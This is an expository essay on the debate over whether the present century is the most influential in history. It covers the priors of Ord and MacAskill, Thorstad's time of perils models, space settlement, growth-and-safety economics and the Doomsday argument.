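These figures are chances of extinction or lock-in. Ord uses them as a prior for the hinge of history claim because he thinks a century with either event would have a good chance of being the most influential. If that chance were one half, his 5 per cent prior would fall to 2.5 per cent, which is still 25,000 times MacAskill's 1 in a million.

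The choice of prior matters more than the rest of the argument. MacAskill's Bayes factor of 100 lifts a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 1,000, but it would raise Ord's prior of 5 per cent to 84 per cent. MacAskill wrote that he had expected to disagree with others mainly about the evidence, and that Ord's reply had shown him otherwise.

Ord added that his prior matters even to someone who is unsure of it. Someone who gives it a weight of 10 per cent, and the rest to a prior close to zero, starts with a probability of about 0.5 per cent. A Bayes factor of 100 raises this to one third.

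### MacAskill's objections

MacAskill felt that Ord was drawing a remarkable conclusion from too little. As he saw it, the hinge of history claim is that almost everything about the fate of the universe will be settled at one point in time, that this point is now, and that almost nobody else has noticed. He found these claims extraordinary and doubted any prior that made them seem ordinary. He then gave four objections that were more specific.

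He first compared being the most influential person with being the strongest. If the first person used Laplace's rule, they would be 50 per cent confident of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew billions would follow. Another commenter noted that using the rule to guess the year with the most supernovas would work equally badly.

Ord agreed that the rule doesn't suit properties like these when you know how many people there will be. He would use it only when the future population is radically uncertain, or when something happening early prevents it from happening later. In the first case, the first person is far more likely than the thousandth to be the strongest, because there may never be a thousandth. In the second, extinction this century would stop any later century from being the most influential, whereas a supernova this year doesn't stop one next year. This answers the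 objection for decisive events, but not for a century that is the most influential for some other reason, such as having unusually well-informed people.

Laplace's rule also gives different answers depending on when you start counting. MacAskill listed several possible starting points, including the start of the information age, the industrial revolution, the birth of civilisation and the origin of mammals. If you start with the industrial revolution, about 250 years ago, this century has roughly a 1 in 5 chance of containing the decisive event. If you start with the first mammals, over 200 million years ago, the chance is less than 1 in 2 million.

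A uniform prior also changes with the group you choose, but MacAskill thinks this is harmless. Your chance of being the funniest person in Scotland is 1 in 5 million, and your chance of being the funniest in Britain is 1 in 65 million, because these are different claims. Whether a lock-in will happen this century is a single claim, so its probability shouldn't depend on where you start the record.

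Ord accepted that an unclear starting date causes problems, but replied that the date matters less when you count lives, because so few people were alive for most of prehistory. This is true if the choice is between starting at the origin of our species and starting at the birth of civilisation, but starting at the industrial revolution would still leave out most of the people who have ever lived. Another commenter pointed out that the uniform prior needs an arbitrary end date as well as a starting date, so Laplace's rule at least removes one arbitrary choice.

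Ord thought uncertainty about when humanity will end also supports a declining prior. He found it natural to expect humanity's most influential times to come near its beginning or its end. But nobody knows when the end will be, so the extra probability for the final centuries is spread thinly over a very long range of possible dates, while the extra probability for the first centuries stays concentrated.

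MacAskill's next objection was that the probabilities don't add up. Suppose there will be exactly three people. Laplace's rule gives the first a 1/2 chance of being the most influential. If it isn't the first, the second has a 1/3 chance, and if it isn't the second either, the third has a 1/4 chance. The total is

$$\frac12 + \frac12\cdot\frac13 + \frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac14 = \frac34$$

but one of the three must be the most influential, so the total should be 1.

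Ord's restriction on the rule also applies to this example, because MacAskill has fixed the population at three. The missing quarter is the chance that nothing decisive happens during the three lifetimes. In that case somebody is still the most influential, but the rule doesn't determine who. To turn the rule into a prior for the hinge of history claim, you have to divide the missing quarter in some other way. Assuming that whoever is alive for a decisive event is the most influential, dividing it equally gives the three people chances of 7/12, 3/12 and 2/12, which add up to 1 and still favour earlier people.

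MacAskill's last objection, which he was less sure of, was that the rule can be applied to too many hypotheses. Kantian values have never been locked in, and neither have fascist values or two kinds of utilitarian values. So the rule gives each of these lock-ins the same probability as a lock-in of any kind, which is inconsistent. If you list enough kinds, the rule also makes it look almost certain that at least one will happen. Twenty independent kinds with a 5 per cent chance each would give a 64 per cent chance of at least one this century.

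Ord accepted the problem and changed the rule. He proposed first estimating, before looking at the record, how long each event would take to have an even chance of happening, with longer times for narrower events. Laplace's rule is then used only to lower the estimate as time passes without the event. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, supports this change, arguing that the plain rule ignores what people already know at the start. In its author's experience, this nearly always makes unprecedented events look too likely. The first humans had no weapon that could have killed everyone, so the plain rule's 1 in 2 chance that their century would be decisive is much too high.

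Ord distinguished a weak version of his argument, that the prior should fall over time, from a strong version, that it should fall as quickly as Laplace's rule implies. MacAskill agreed that earlier people are more likely to be influential but thought Ord's prior too extreme. In his later chapter, MacAskill notes that people born later have fewer future lives to affect, but finds this makes little difference because the first person ever has only twice as many lives ahead as the median person. That comparison accounts for the shrinking future but not for pre-emption, which can make the prior fall much more steeply.

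### Why nothing decisive has happened yet

A commenter asked Ord how likely it was, under his prior, that the most influential century had already passed. Ord answered, "Quite high," and admitted that this was a problem for his prior but not for MacAskill's. Laplace's rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without a decisive event. Ord thought this counted against the prior without quite ruling it out. He added that anyone unsure whether the decisive event has already happened, perhaps when the major world religions formed, should take that possibility more seriously.

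The chance of an uneventful past depends on the unit of time. If you count 200,000 years instead of 2,000 centuries, it falls to about 1 in 200,000, while the forecast for the next hundred years stays at about 1 in 2,000. Under Jeffreys's version, the chance is higher, at about 1 in 80 when you count centuries. The past's improbability is therefore partly a product of the mathematics, but some of it remains in every version Ord proposed.

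The uneventful past is evidence against Ord's prior as well as against a high hazard rate. In the discussion, one reply suggested starting with several priors and using the 2,000 uneventful centuries to update the weight on each. This would strongly favour a prior on which decisive events are very rare. Ord agreed that this might weaken or remove his argument that even a small weight on his prior makes a large difference.

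Jeffreys had made a similar complaint about Laplace's rule. As *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (2023) recounts, he thought the rule gave too little confidence in laws that had never failed, and said that its answer "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". To fix this, he gave the law itself a separate share of the prior. Suppose you give equal prior probability to Laplace's rule and to the hypothesis that decisive events never happen. After 2,000 centuries without one, your probability for Laplace's rule should be only 1 in 2,002, and the chance of a decisive event this century is about 1 in 4 million.

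Ord's idea of choosing a starting time scale allows a less drastic correction. Let *T* be the number of lives after which you would have given the event an even chance of having happened. In the simplest version of this approach, the chance of nothing decisive happening during the first *n* lives is *T*/(*T* + *n*). If nothing has, the chance of the event during the next *m* lives is

$$\frac{m}{T+n+m}$$

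The table uses 100 billion past lives and 5 billion for the coming century, to match Ord's share of one in 20.

| Lives needed for an even chance of a decisive event (*T*) | Chance of nothing decisive by now | Chance of a decisive event this century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1% | 4.7% |
| 100 billion | 50% | 2.4% |
| 900 billion | 90% | 0.5% |
| 9,900 billion | 99% | 0.05% |

A prior that gives a 50 per cent chance to a past without extinction or lock-in only halves Ord's estimate of 5 per cent. Raising that chance to 99 per cent means cutting his estimate about a hundredfold, which still leaves it 500 times higher than MacAskill's 1 in a million. This problem affects Ord's weak version much less than his 5 per cent estimate.

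All these calculations assume that the hazard rate has stayed the same. For nearly all of the 2,000 centuries, nobody could have caused human extinction or made a set of values permanent. Humanity's survival through those centuries shows that natural risks are low, but it provides little evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons or AI. The record of quiet centuries can neither support nor refute the claim that technology has raised the hazard rate, so that claim has to rest on evidence about the technology.

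### High influence in a short future

Another commenter objected that Ord's prior makes high influence likely only if the future is short. If humanity's total population will be 1,000 times the number who have lived so far, the chance that we are the ones with high influence over that future is only about 1 in 1,000. Longtermists care most about such large futures, so the prior seems to give them little reason to work on extinction risk. The commenter thought Ord could avoid this problem only by adding the observation that we live extremely early, which would itself need explaining.

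Ord replied that he had once shared this intuition, but that the mathematics works out differently. He used a rule from Richard Gott's version of the Doomsday argument, which gives us an *x* per cent chance of being in the first *x* per cent of all people. The chance that the total population will be more than *x* times the number so far is then 1/*x*. There is a 1 in 2 chance that at least as many people will follow us as have already lived, and only a 1 in a million chance that we are in the first millionth. But the expected total, as a multiple of the number so far, is

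$$\int_1^\infty x\cdot\frac{1}{x^2}\,dx = \int_1^\infty \frac{1}{x}\,dx = \infty$$

A future ten times as large is about a tenth as likely, so every tenfold increase in size adds the same amount to the expected population. With 100 billion people so far, each tenfold increase adds about 230 billion. The increases have no limit, so the total is infinite. The expected population can therefore be enormous even if the future is likely to be short, and preventing extinction could still have enormous expected value.

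Ord warned that this result may be fragile. If you were certain there would never be more than 10^100 people, the expected total would be only about 20 trillion, which is less than the hundred trillion future people in the smaller of MacAskill's two estimates.

The commenter compared the calculation to the St Petersburg paradox, a game with a 1 in 2 chance of winning 2 units, a 1 in 4 chance of winning 4, a 1 in 8 chance of winning 8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected winnings, so they are infinite. But if the prizes are powers of 1.99 instead of 2, the expected winnings are only 199. A slight change to the shape of Ord's prior could likewise make the expected future finite.

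Ord's reply shows that the prior doesn't make the future too small to be worth saving. That point about expected value is all that people who want to prevent extinction need. But the reply doesn't show that this century is likely to be the most influential in a very long future, which is what MacAskill's version of the hinge of history claim, with its vast future population, requires. Ord acknowledged that his point was not quite the same as the objection about influence.

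### Pre-emption and growing populations

Shulman gave two reasons to expect a unit of resources to have less influence over time. A later century may come after a decisive event, and it will probably have many more people. He thought both reasons favour early periods "intensely", as long as those periods have some real chance of extinction or lock-in and have longtermists who can do something about it.

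The two reasons reinforce each other. Suppose a later period would be 100 times as likely as this one to settle the future if humanity reached it with the future still open. Suppose also that there is a 90 per cent chance that something decisive happens before then, and that the later population is a billion times as large. If influence is shared equally, each person's influence compared with ours is

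$$\frac{100 \times 0.1}{10^9} = 10^{-8}$$

or 1 in 100 million. Shulman thought that differences in population would usually outweigh differences in danger, which he expected to be no more than a few powers of ten.

Shulman would spread the chance of lock-in over levels of technology more than over calendar years. That chance rises as people learn to make a civilisation permanent or destroy it, and falls afterwards because a decisive event has probably already happened. On this view, influence peaks when this technology is arriving and the population is still small by later standards, rather than in the Stone Age.

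One commenter doubted that a small population always increases influence. If every century had a tenth as many people, each person would control a larger share of the world's resources but could benefit fewer people, and the two effects would seem to cancel out. Similarly, if the population fell by 20 per cent every century for ever, people in later centuries would each control a larger share but have fewer people left to benefit. The effect on influence depends on how small a population is compared with later ones, which still favours the present if humanity later settles the galaxy.

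MacAskill replied to Shulman that a distant century could still matter greatly if humanity reached it with a small population and its future still undecided. The economist Martin Weitzman had similarly argued that an uncertain discount rate should fall towards its lowest possible value for the very distant future, because only the scenarios with low rates still count by then. Shulman thought this argument fails if there is a limit to how good the future can be. An altruist whose share of the world's wealth grows from 99 to 99.9 per cent can hardly do ten times as much good, so the extra influence in these unlikely scenarios can't keep making up for their falling probability.

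### Pre-emption as a discount rate

In the 2019 discussion, MacAskill said that a period's influence is reduced by the chance that something decisive has already happened. He drops this factor in a footnote to the 2022 chapter, where he calls Ord's prior a "red herring" and repeats his main objections to it. He agrees that earlier centuries are more likely to have people in them and to come before any lock-in, but he says this belongs in δ, the discount rate in Trammell's model, not in influence.

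Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, studies how a philanthropist should divide spending between the present and the future when costs, interest rates and discount rates can all change. If *I*ₜ is MacAskill's measure of influence at time *t* and *x*ₜ is the amount the donor spends then, the donor tries to maximise

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\delta t}\, I_t\, \frac{x_t^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}\,dt$$

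Here γ measures how quickly the returns to further spending fall, and δ reduces the weight of later times. The discount and the influence appear only as a product, so moving the risk of pre-emption from one to the other does not change when the donor should spend, as long as the donor counts that risk exactly once.

Counting pre-emption as part of influence can change which century is the most influential. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a decisive event this century, and people in the next century will have 1.2 times our influence if none happens. On MacAskill's 2022 approach, the next century is more influential. If pre-emption counts, the next century has only 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 times our influence, so this century is more influential.

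MacAskill's definition seems to favour the second answer, because it measures *expected* good using our present probabilities. We think there is some chance that nobody will be alive in the next century, or that a regime will have taken away people's choices, and this lowers the good we should expect anyone to do then. To leave out that chance, he has to define a later century's influence on the assumption that humanity reaches it with its future still open. He can do that, but we would then have to apply the discount separately to answer the donor's question.

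The size of the discount matters too. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, works out the best plan for a single spender with a constant interest rate *r* and no change in influence. The spender should use up a fixed fraction of the remaining fund each year:

$$\alpha = \frac{r\gamma - r + \delta}{\gamma}$$

When γ is 1, which means doubling spending always adds the same amount of good, the interest rate cancels out and the fraction is δ. If α is zero or negative, there is no best plan, because waiting longer always does more good.

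Trammell's δ includes any preference for earlier benefits, which many altruists don't have. He cites a survey of effective altruists in which 44 per cent of the 377 people who answered the question gave no extra weight to the present. For them, δ consists only of risks such as pre-emption and the loss of the fund.

If Ord is right that a decisive event has a 5 per cent chance of happening this century, pre-emption adds only about 0.05 per cent a year to the discount rate. With γ at 1 and no other risks, a donor with a million dollars should then spend about 500 dollars in the first year and invest the rest. Trammell finds that, in the simplest cases, a patient donor should spend nothing at first if other funders are less patient, because those funders will already be paying for the early work.

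Ord's prior could therefore be right and still give donors very little reason to hurry. The formula treats the risk as fixed, so money spent now can't reduce it. If donors can reduce it, that benefit belongs in *I*ₜ, and a prior about when decisive events happen doesn't determine its size.

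## If extinction risk is high now and falls later

Laplace's rule assumes that the hazard rate is unknown but constant, but many people who worry about extinction think it changes. On the time of perils view, humanity is passing through a period of unusually high extinction risk and will be much safer afterwards if it survives. This view and the prospect of lock-in are the two main reasons people have given for believing the hinge of history claim.

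### From Sagan to Ord

The name "time of perils" comes from a 1990s passage by the American astronomer Carl Sagan, which MacAskill quotes. Sagan imagined a story that might repeat on many worlds. Intelligent life slowly evolves, discovers the laws of nature and gains the power to save and take lives on a scale never seen before. Some civilisations limit how they use this power and pass safely through the time of perils, while others perish.

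MacAskill believes that Sagan influenced Parfit, who also thought the danger could pass within a few centuries. Ord later defended the view in *The Precipice* (2020). He argues that humanity can now destroy itself for the first time, while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly". He thinks that over the next few centuries humanity will either act decisively to protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose its future.

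Ord dates the change to the invention of nuclear weapons. In a Future of Life Institute interview about his book *The Precipice*, he says that natural risks must be below about 1 in 1,000 per century, because humanity has survived them for 2,000 centuries. If the risk had been 1 in 100 per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about 2 in a billion. At 1 in 1,000, it would have been about 14 per cent. Ord thinks the total risk is now substantially higher than the natural risk and has only grown since the first nuclear weapons.

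### Why high risk is not enough

High extinction risk this century isn't enough to make it special. MacAskill points out that if the risk will be even higher later, those later times might be more important. If the risk stays high forever, humanity probably doesn't have a very long future to protect. People also have to be able to reduce the risk.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, works out what happens if the risk never falls. He starts from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, and every century carries the same extinction risk *r*. The expected value of the future, including this century, is

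$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave all later risks as they were. Humanity's chance of surviving the century goes up by *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of everything after it. The gain is therefore

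$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

and the level of risk cancels out. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth removes two percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is a tenth of a century. Cutting a 1 per cent risk by a tenth removes only a tenth of a percentage point, but survival is worth 100 centuries, so the gain is the same. A more dangerous world has more risk to remove but less future to save.

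Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only one century. In Thorstad's example, an action that cuts the risk by a trillionth gains a trillionth of a century. If ten billion people live in a century, that is worth about a hundredth of one person's life, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

People who reach the next century can gain exactly as much by cutting their century's risk by the same proportion. A constant risk, however high, therefore gives this century no advantage over the next except pre-emption.

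Thorstad tries several changes to the model, and most of them help little while the risk stays at 20 per cent:

- If people could cut the risk by a tenth in every future century at once, they would gain only five-ninths of a century.
- If the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains half a century.
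- If value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century is worth a hundred times as much as the first, the same cut gains four and a half centuries.

With squared growth and a risk of 0.2 per cent, the gain would be almost 50,000 centuries. Growth in value therefore strengthens the case for preventing extinction far more if the risk is low. Thorstad concludes that people who think the risk is high undermine their own case unless they also expect the risk to fall. He adds that some efforts to prevent extinction may still be worth their cost just for the benefit to people alive today.

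### If the risk falls after this century

Suppose instead that the extinction risk is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later century. Surviving this century is now worth 10,000 centuries. Cutting the risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 1 in 60, so the gain is

$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{6} \times 10{,}000\,v \approx 167\,v$$

or about 167 centuries. If people in the next century cut their own risk by a tenth, they will gain only a tenth of a century. Even if they eliminate it, they will gain just one.

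If a unit of resources cuts extinction risk by the same proportion in both centuries, this century has about 1,667 times as much influence as the next. That is the ratio of the present risk to the later one. Any lasting fall in risk would therefore put this century ahead of the next, but the fall would have to be much larger to support Thorstad's conclusion about the enormous value of preventing extinction.

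The ranking depends heavily on the assumption of proportional cuts. Suppose a unit of resources instead lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000 in either century. Survival is worth 10,000 centuries in both cases, so the gain is a tenth of a century in both, and only pre-emption favours the present. The advantage of a dangerous century is that it has more risk to remove. The same resources may therefore remove more of it, since people can begin with the easiest measures. But Thorstad notes that halving a large risk may be harder than halving a small one, so 1,667 is probably too high.

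The dangerous period might also last longer than a century. The table gives Thorstad's results for a 20 per cent risk per century during that period. Each entry is the number of centuries gained by cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1 in 100 per century | Later risk of 1 in 1,000 | Later risk of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
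| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The gain shrinks as the period grows longer because humanity is less likely to reach safety. (Thorstad's text mistakenly attaches the figure of 160 to a later risk of 1 in 1,000, but his formula agrees with the table.)

A longer period of danger also makes this century less special. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 for three centuries and 1 in 10,000 after that. Cutting one century's risk by a tenth gains 116 centuries if people do it now, 139 if they do it in the next century and 167 if they do it in the one after. But humanity might not survive to make the later cuts, and after allowing for this, all three are worth 116 centuries from today's point of view.

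The time of perils view therefore supports Parfit's claim about the next few centuries better than the claim about this one. If the measure of influence excludes pre-emption, as MacAskill's 2022 approach does, the last dangerous century is the most influential. For this century to be the most influential, its risk would have to be higher than in the rest of the dangerous period, or people now would need better opportunities to reduce it.

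### If the greater danger comes later

In Lewis's example from the discussion under *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the risks come in the opposite order, with 1 per cent this century and 10 per cent in the next. Let *F* be the value of everything after those two centuries, and suppose it is so large that the two centuries themselves hardly count. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains

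$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.9\,F = 0.0009\,F$$

because humanity still has to survive the next century. Cutting the next century's risk by a tenth gains

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.99\,F = 0.0099\,F$$

which is eleven times as much. This already allows for the 1 per cent chance that humanity never reaches the next century.

The arithmetic doesn't support Lewis's advice to favour this century somewhat. Humanity has to survive both dangers whichever comes first, so the order makes almost no difference to the value of reducing either.

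His advice makes more sense as a division of labour. Only people alive now can deal with this century's danger, while people in the next century can deal with theirs. But a donor who can invest money for them has good reason to do so. The answer changes if the best time to reduce the 10 per cent risk is before it arrives, as may be true of engineered diseases.

### How high the risk might be

The 1 in 6 in these examples is Ord's 2020 estimate of the risk over the next hundred years. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Precipice*, he put the risk from AI alone at 1 in 10, the largest part of the total. He put the risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000 and from all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000.

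These are one person's judgements about existential risk, which includes both extinction and disasters that people survive but that permanently destroy humanity's potential, such as a collapse with no recovery. Ord's figure for extinction alone would presumably be lower than 1 in 6.

Other well-known estimates measure different risks. In 2003 the British astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50 per cent chance of collapsing by 2100, but survivors might rebuild. In 2008 participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 19 per cent. People who attend such a conference may be more worried than other experts. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) attributes an estimate of "nearly 1 in 5" to FHI and describes it as an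 estimate of existential risk, but the figure appears to come from the same conference survey.

Estimates of "catastrophe" are even harder to compare. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, mentions one definition that requires only 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another that requires the death of a tenth of the world's population. A catastrophe could meet either definition and still leave billions of people alive.

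The estimates by Rees, the conference participants and Ord all predate the recent rapid progress in AI, so they are a poor guide to today's risk. But even if the risk this century is much lower than they estimated, reducing it can still gain far more than reducing the risk in later centuries. If this century's risk is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 6, and later centuries still have a risk of 1 in 10,000, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains ten centuries. That is 100 times as much as the same proportional cut would gain in the next century. This century has no such advantage if the risk stays at 1 in 100 in later centuries.

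### Whether the risk is likely to fall

The later risk of 1 in 10,000 in the main example equals Ord's estimate of natural risk. The example therefore assumes that people will eliminate practically every human-made danger and never create another. Thorstad thinks the usual reason for believing that the risk is high now is also a reason to doubt that it will fall. If new technology has made the world dangerous, more powerful technology may make it more dangerous still.

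Anyone who expects a vast future has to reject that forecast. At a risk of 1 per cent per century, the chance of lasting for 10,000 centuries is about 2 in 10^44. If the risk is high now and humanity still lasts for millions of centuries, as in the vast futures that MacAskill considers, the risk must fall at some point, which would make the present a time of perils. Thorstad's doubts are reasons to think such futures are unlikely, but they don't show that people now would have little influence if one came about.

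In a later online discussion, Thorstad granted that even a one in a million chance that a strong version of the time of perils hypothesis is true would, on many assumptions, make preventing extinction astronomically valuable. He described his approach as "shedding zeroes", in contrast to critics who try to refute longtermism with a single argument.

Even a small chance that the risk will fall can also affect the ranking. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the risk drops from 1 in 6 to 1 in 10,000 after this century and a 99 per cent chance that it never drops. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then adds about 1.8 centuries to humanity's expected future, while the same proportional cut next century adds a tenth of a century. This century has that advantage only if the drop would come at its end. If people in the next century will have the same reason to expect a drop at the end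 of theirs, they will have just as much influence.

### Settling other planets

The most concrete reason to expect extinction risk to fall is that if humanity lived on several planets, a single disaster could no longer reach everyone. Sagan thought every civilisation must travel into space to survive, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that settling space is humanity's only real prospect of long-term survival. If each of two planets had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its whole population in a century, the chance of losing both would be 1 in a million.

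Settling other planets protects well against asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, which are very unlikely to happen on two planets at about the same time. But those risks are already small. MacAskill notes that astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across and over 95 per cent of those more than one kilometre across. Many mammals survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and humans live in far more varied places and can prepare for a long period of cold.

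MacAskill thinks survivors would very probably rebuild civilisation even if an asteroid destroyed it. Farming began independently in several places, and a single American mine holds more coal than the whole world used between 1770 and 1830. On Ord's figures, eliminating every natural risk would lower this century's total risk only from about 16.67 to 16.66 per cent.

Human-made dangers are much less likely to stay on one planet. MacAskill doubts that living on several planets would protect people from a hostile superintelligence, since killing everyone in two planetary systems would be only slightly harder for it than killing everyone in one. He has the same doubt about lasting totalitarian rule, doomsday cults powerful enough to kill everyone, and a civilisation that settles on the wrong moral view.

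Thorstad doubts that "a few stubborn Martian colonists" would stop a machine that had taken over the Earth. He also doubts that scientists who had released a disease to kill everyone on Earth would be unable to get it to Mars. The disease example is less convincing, because it assumes that the attackers want to reach Mars. If the release were accidental, the months-long journey to Mars would give the colonists time to close their ports. Settlement might therefore considerably lower the risk from engineered diseases but do little about AI, which accounts for most of Ord's estimate.

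Greater distances could help more. Ćirković points out that if nothing can travel faster than light, people in distant star systems might have years to prepare for a danger spreading towards them. Thorstad replies that humanity will not spread that far for many millennia. If the risk stays at 1 in 6 per century for 5,000 years, humanity's chance of surviving that long is about 1 in 9,000. Some writers also think that settling space would add to the danger, for instance by causing wars.

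In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) criticises Thorstad's treatment of settlement but shares some of his pessimism. He suspects that humanity won't last in the long run without "a real game-changer", and doesn't think reducing one risk at a time would be enough. Settlement could be that game-changer only if it came early enough and spread people far enough apart. A small colony on Mars this century probably wouldn't meet either condition.

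### Growing wiser

Sagan and Ord both saw the main problem as a lack of wisdom. Sagan wrote that if people kept gaining power but not wisdom, "we will surely destroy ourselves". Bostrom suggests that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudice declines and people get used to thinking about global risks. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may still acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. He thinks a civilisation could have these virtues even if the average person in it did not.

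Thorstad objects that they don't explain why humanity should grow much wiser or how this would reduce the risk so far. He takes unity among countries as a test case. A country with 5 per cent of the world's people has reason to count only 5 per cent of the harm from human extinction. If all such countries acted as one, they would count all of it, so preventing extinction would become at most 20 times as important to them. Thorstad thinks this increase is far too small to lower the risk as much as needed.

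If the risk fell twentyfold, from 1 in 6 to 1 in 120, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would gain two centuries instead of 167. Thorstad is therefore right that the value wouldn't be astronomical, but it would still be 20 times the gain from cutting the next century's risk by a tenth.

His limit of 20 also applies only to how much governments care about the risk. Unity might lower the risk in other ways. Countries that no longer feared each other would have less reason to build dangerous weapons or rush untested technology, so the risk could fall by much more than their concern rose. But a united world would create its own danger, because there would be nobody outside it to resist a bad government.

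Some countries have tried to make government more patient by creating commissioners or citizens' assemblies to represent future people, and these have led governments to take climate change more seriously. But Thorstad doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are, especially one that asked them for great sacrifices for the sake of people in the distant future. Perhaps several virtues together would reduce the risk enough, but he has found no detailed argument that they would.

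### Making technology safer

Thorstad thinks the best argument for a fall in risk is probably the economic one in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and growth* (2020). As people become richer, each extra purchase adds less to their lives, while they have more to lose if they die, so they have reason to spend a growing share of their resources on safety. Some economists think pollution follows a similar path, rising while a country industrialises and falling once it is rich.

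Aschenbrenner divides the economy into one sector that makes consumer goods and another that makes people safer. If *C* is the output of consumer goods and *H* the output of safety, the risk at time *t* is

$$\text{risk}_t = k\,\frac{C_t^{\varepsilon}}{H_t^{\beta}}$$

where *k*, ε and β are constants. If ε and β are both 1, doubling the output of consumer goods and quadrupling the output of safety would halve the risk. Aschenbrenner proves that under certain conditions the best plan is to move workers and research into safety so quickly that the risk falls towards zero. Humanity then has a real chance of lasting for billions of years, even if the risk first rises for several centuries.

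Thorstad's main objection is that the risks from AI and engineered diseases come from advances in technology, which both sectors use, rather than from consumption. Aschenbrenner's proof may therefore not apply to these risks. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one commenter suggested, without having checked, that the result depends mostly on the assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast. If so, the main question is whether safety research can do that.

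Safety research may sometimes add to the danger. A system for deflecting asteroids could protect the Earth, but people could also use it for mining or war, and might send an asteroid towards the planet. Ord thinks developing such a system would be a bad idea because an impact caused this way is more likely than a natural one. Research in other fields may have fewer harmful uses, so the example shows only that safety research doesn't always reduce risk.

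Aschenbrenner's result also describes what people should do, and they may not do it. Everyone benefits when one country makes the world safer, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others. Short election cycles make this worse. Anyone who says, as Ord does, that the world badly neglects extinction risk can't easily assume that the world will soon spend the right amount on reducing it.

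### AI as a way out of danger

AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single power able to manage every other risk. This could happen much sooner than we settle distant stars or become a wiser species. Thorstad leaves this argument out because he thinks it raises too many questions for a single paper.

The danger from AI may also be temporary. If it comes mainly from creating the first superintelligence, people who get through that successfully won't face it again. On Ord's figures, though, removing the risk from AI would cut the total risk by only a little more than half, unless AI also helped people control the remaining dangers. He puts the total at 1 in 6 and the risk from AI at 1 in 10, which leaves about 1 in 14 from everything else, assuming the AI risk is independent of the others.

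A single power strong enough to do that could probably also make its rule permanent, so the time of perils would end in lock-in. If that power had bad values, the lock-in would be an existential catastrophe, even though humanity had survived.

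## Whether seeming to live at the most influential time is evidence of a short future

If humanity survives the time of perils and then lasts for millions of centuries, people alive now belong to a tiny and very influential minority. If it dies out soon, they make up a much larger share of everyone who ever lives, so their influence is less surprising. Our seeming so influential may therefore be evidence that the future will be short. This idea comes from the Doomsday argument, in which the evidence for a short future is how early in history we live.

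### The Doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed the Doomsday argument. Suppose you draw a ticket from a box that holds either ten tickets, numbered 1 to 10, or a thousand, numbered 1 to 1,000. If you draw number 7, the box is probably the small one, because you were 100 times as likely to draw that number from the small box as from the large one. Carter and Leslie treat your place in the order of human births like the number on the ticket, so an early place is evidence that few people will ever live.

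Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, supposes that either 100 billion or 100 trillion people will ever live, and that you are the 60 billionth. Under the self-sampling assumption, your place is 1,000 times as likely in the smaller population. If you started out 95 per cent confident of the larger population, your odds for it fall from 19:1 to 19:1,000. You are now about 98 per cent confident that humanity will die out early, though you have learned nothing about weapons or diseases.

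Most people don't accept this conclusion, but they disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Bostrom objects that the argument depends too heavily on the choice of reference class. If our distant descendants are too different from us to count as people we might have been, their number doesn't affect the calculation. Mogensen doesn't find this decisive, because all reasoning from frequencies involves choosing a group. An insurer estimating a driver's risk also has to decide whether to compare him with people of his age, town or profession.

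### How the self-indication assumption cancels it

Another response uses the self-indication assumption, the rule that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Under this rule, if one hypothesis has 1,000 times as many observers as another, your odds for it are multiplied by 1,000. In Mogensen's example, the odds for the larger population rise from 19:1 to 19,000:1. Learning your place in the order of births then divides them by 1,000, which brings them back to 19:1.

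MacAskill accepts the self-indication assumption and agrees that it neutralises the Doomsday argument, but adds that this doesn't settle whether we are among the most influential people ever. The assumption affects only how likely each total number of people is. If you know that *n* people will ever live, your prior chance of being the most influential is 1/*n* whether or not you accept it.

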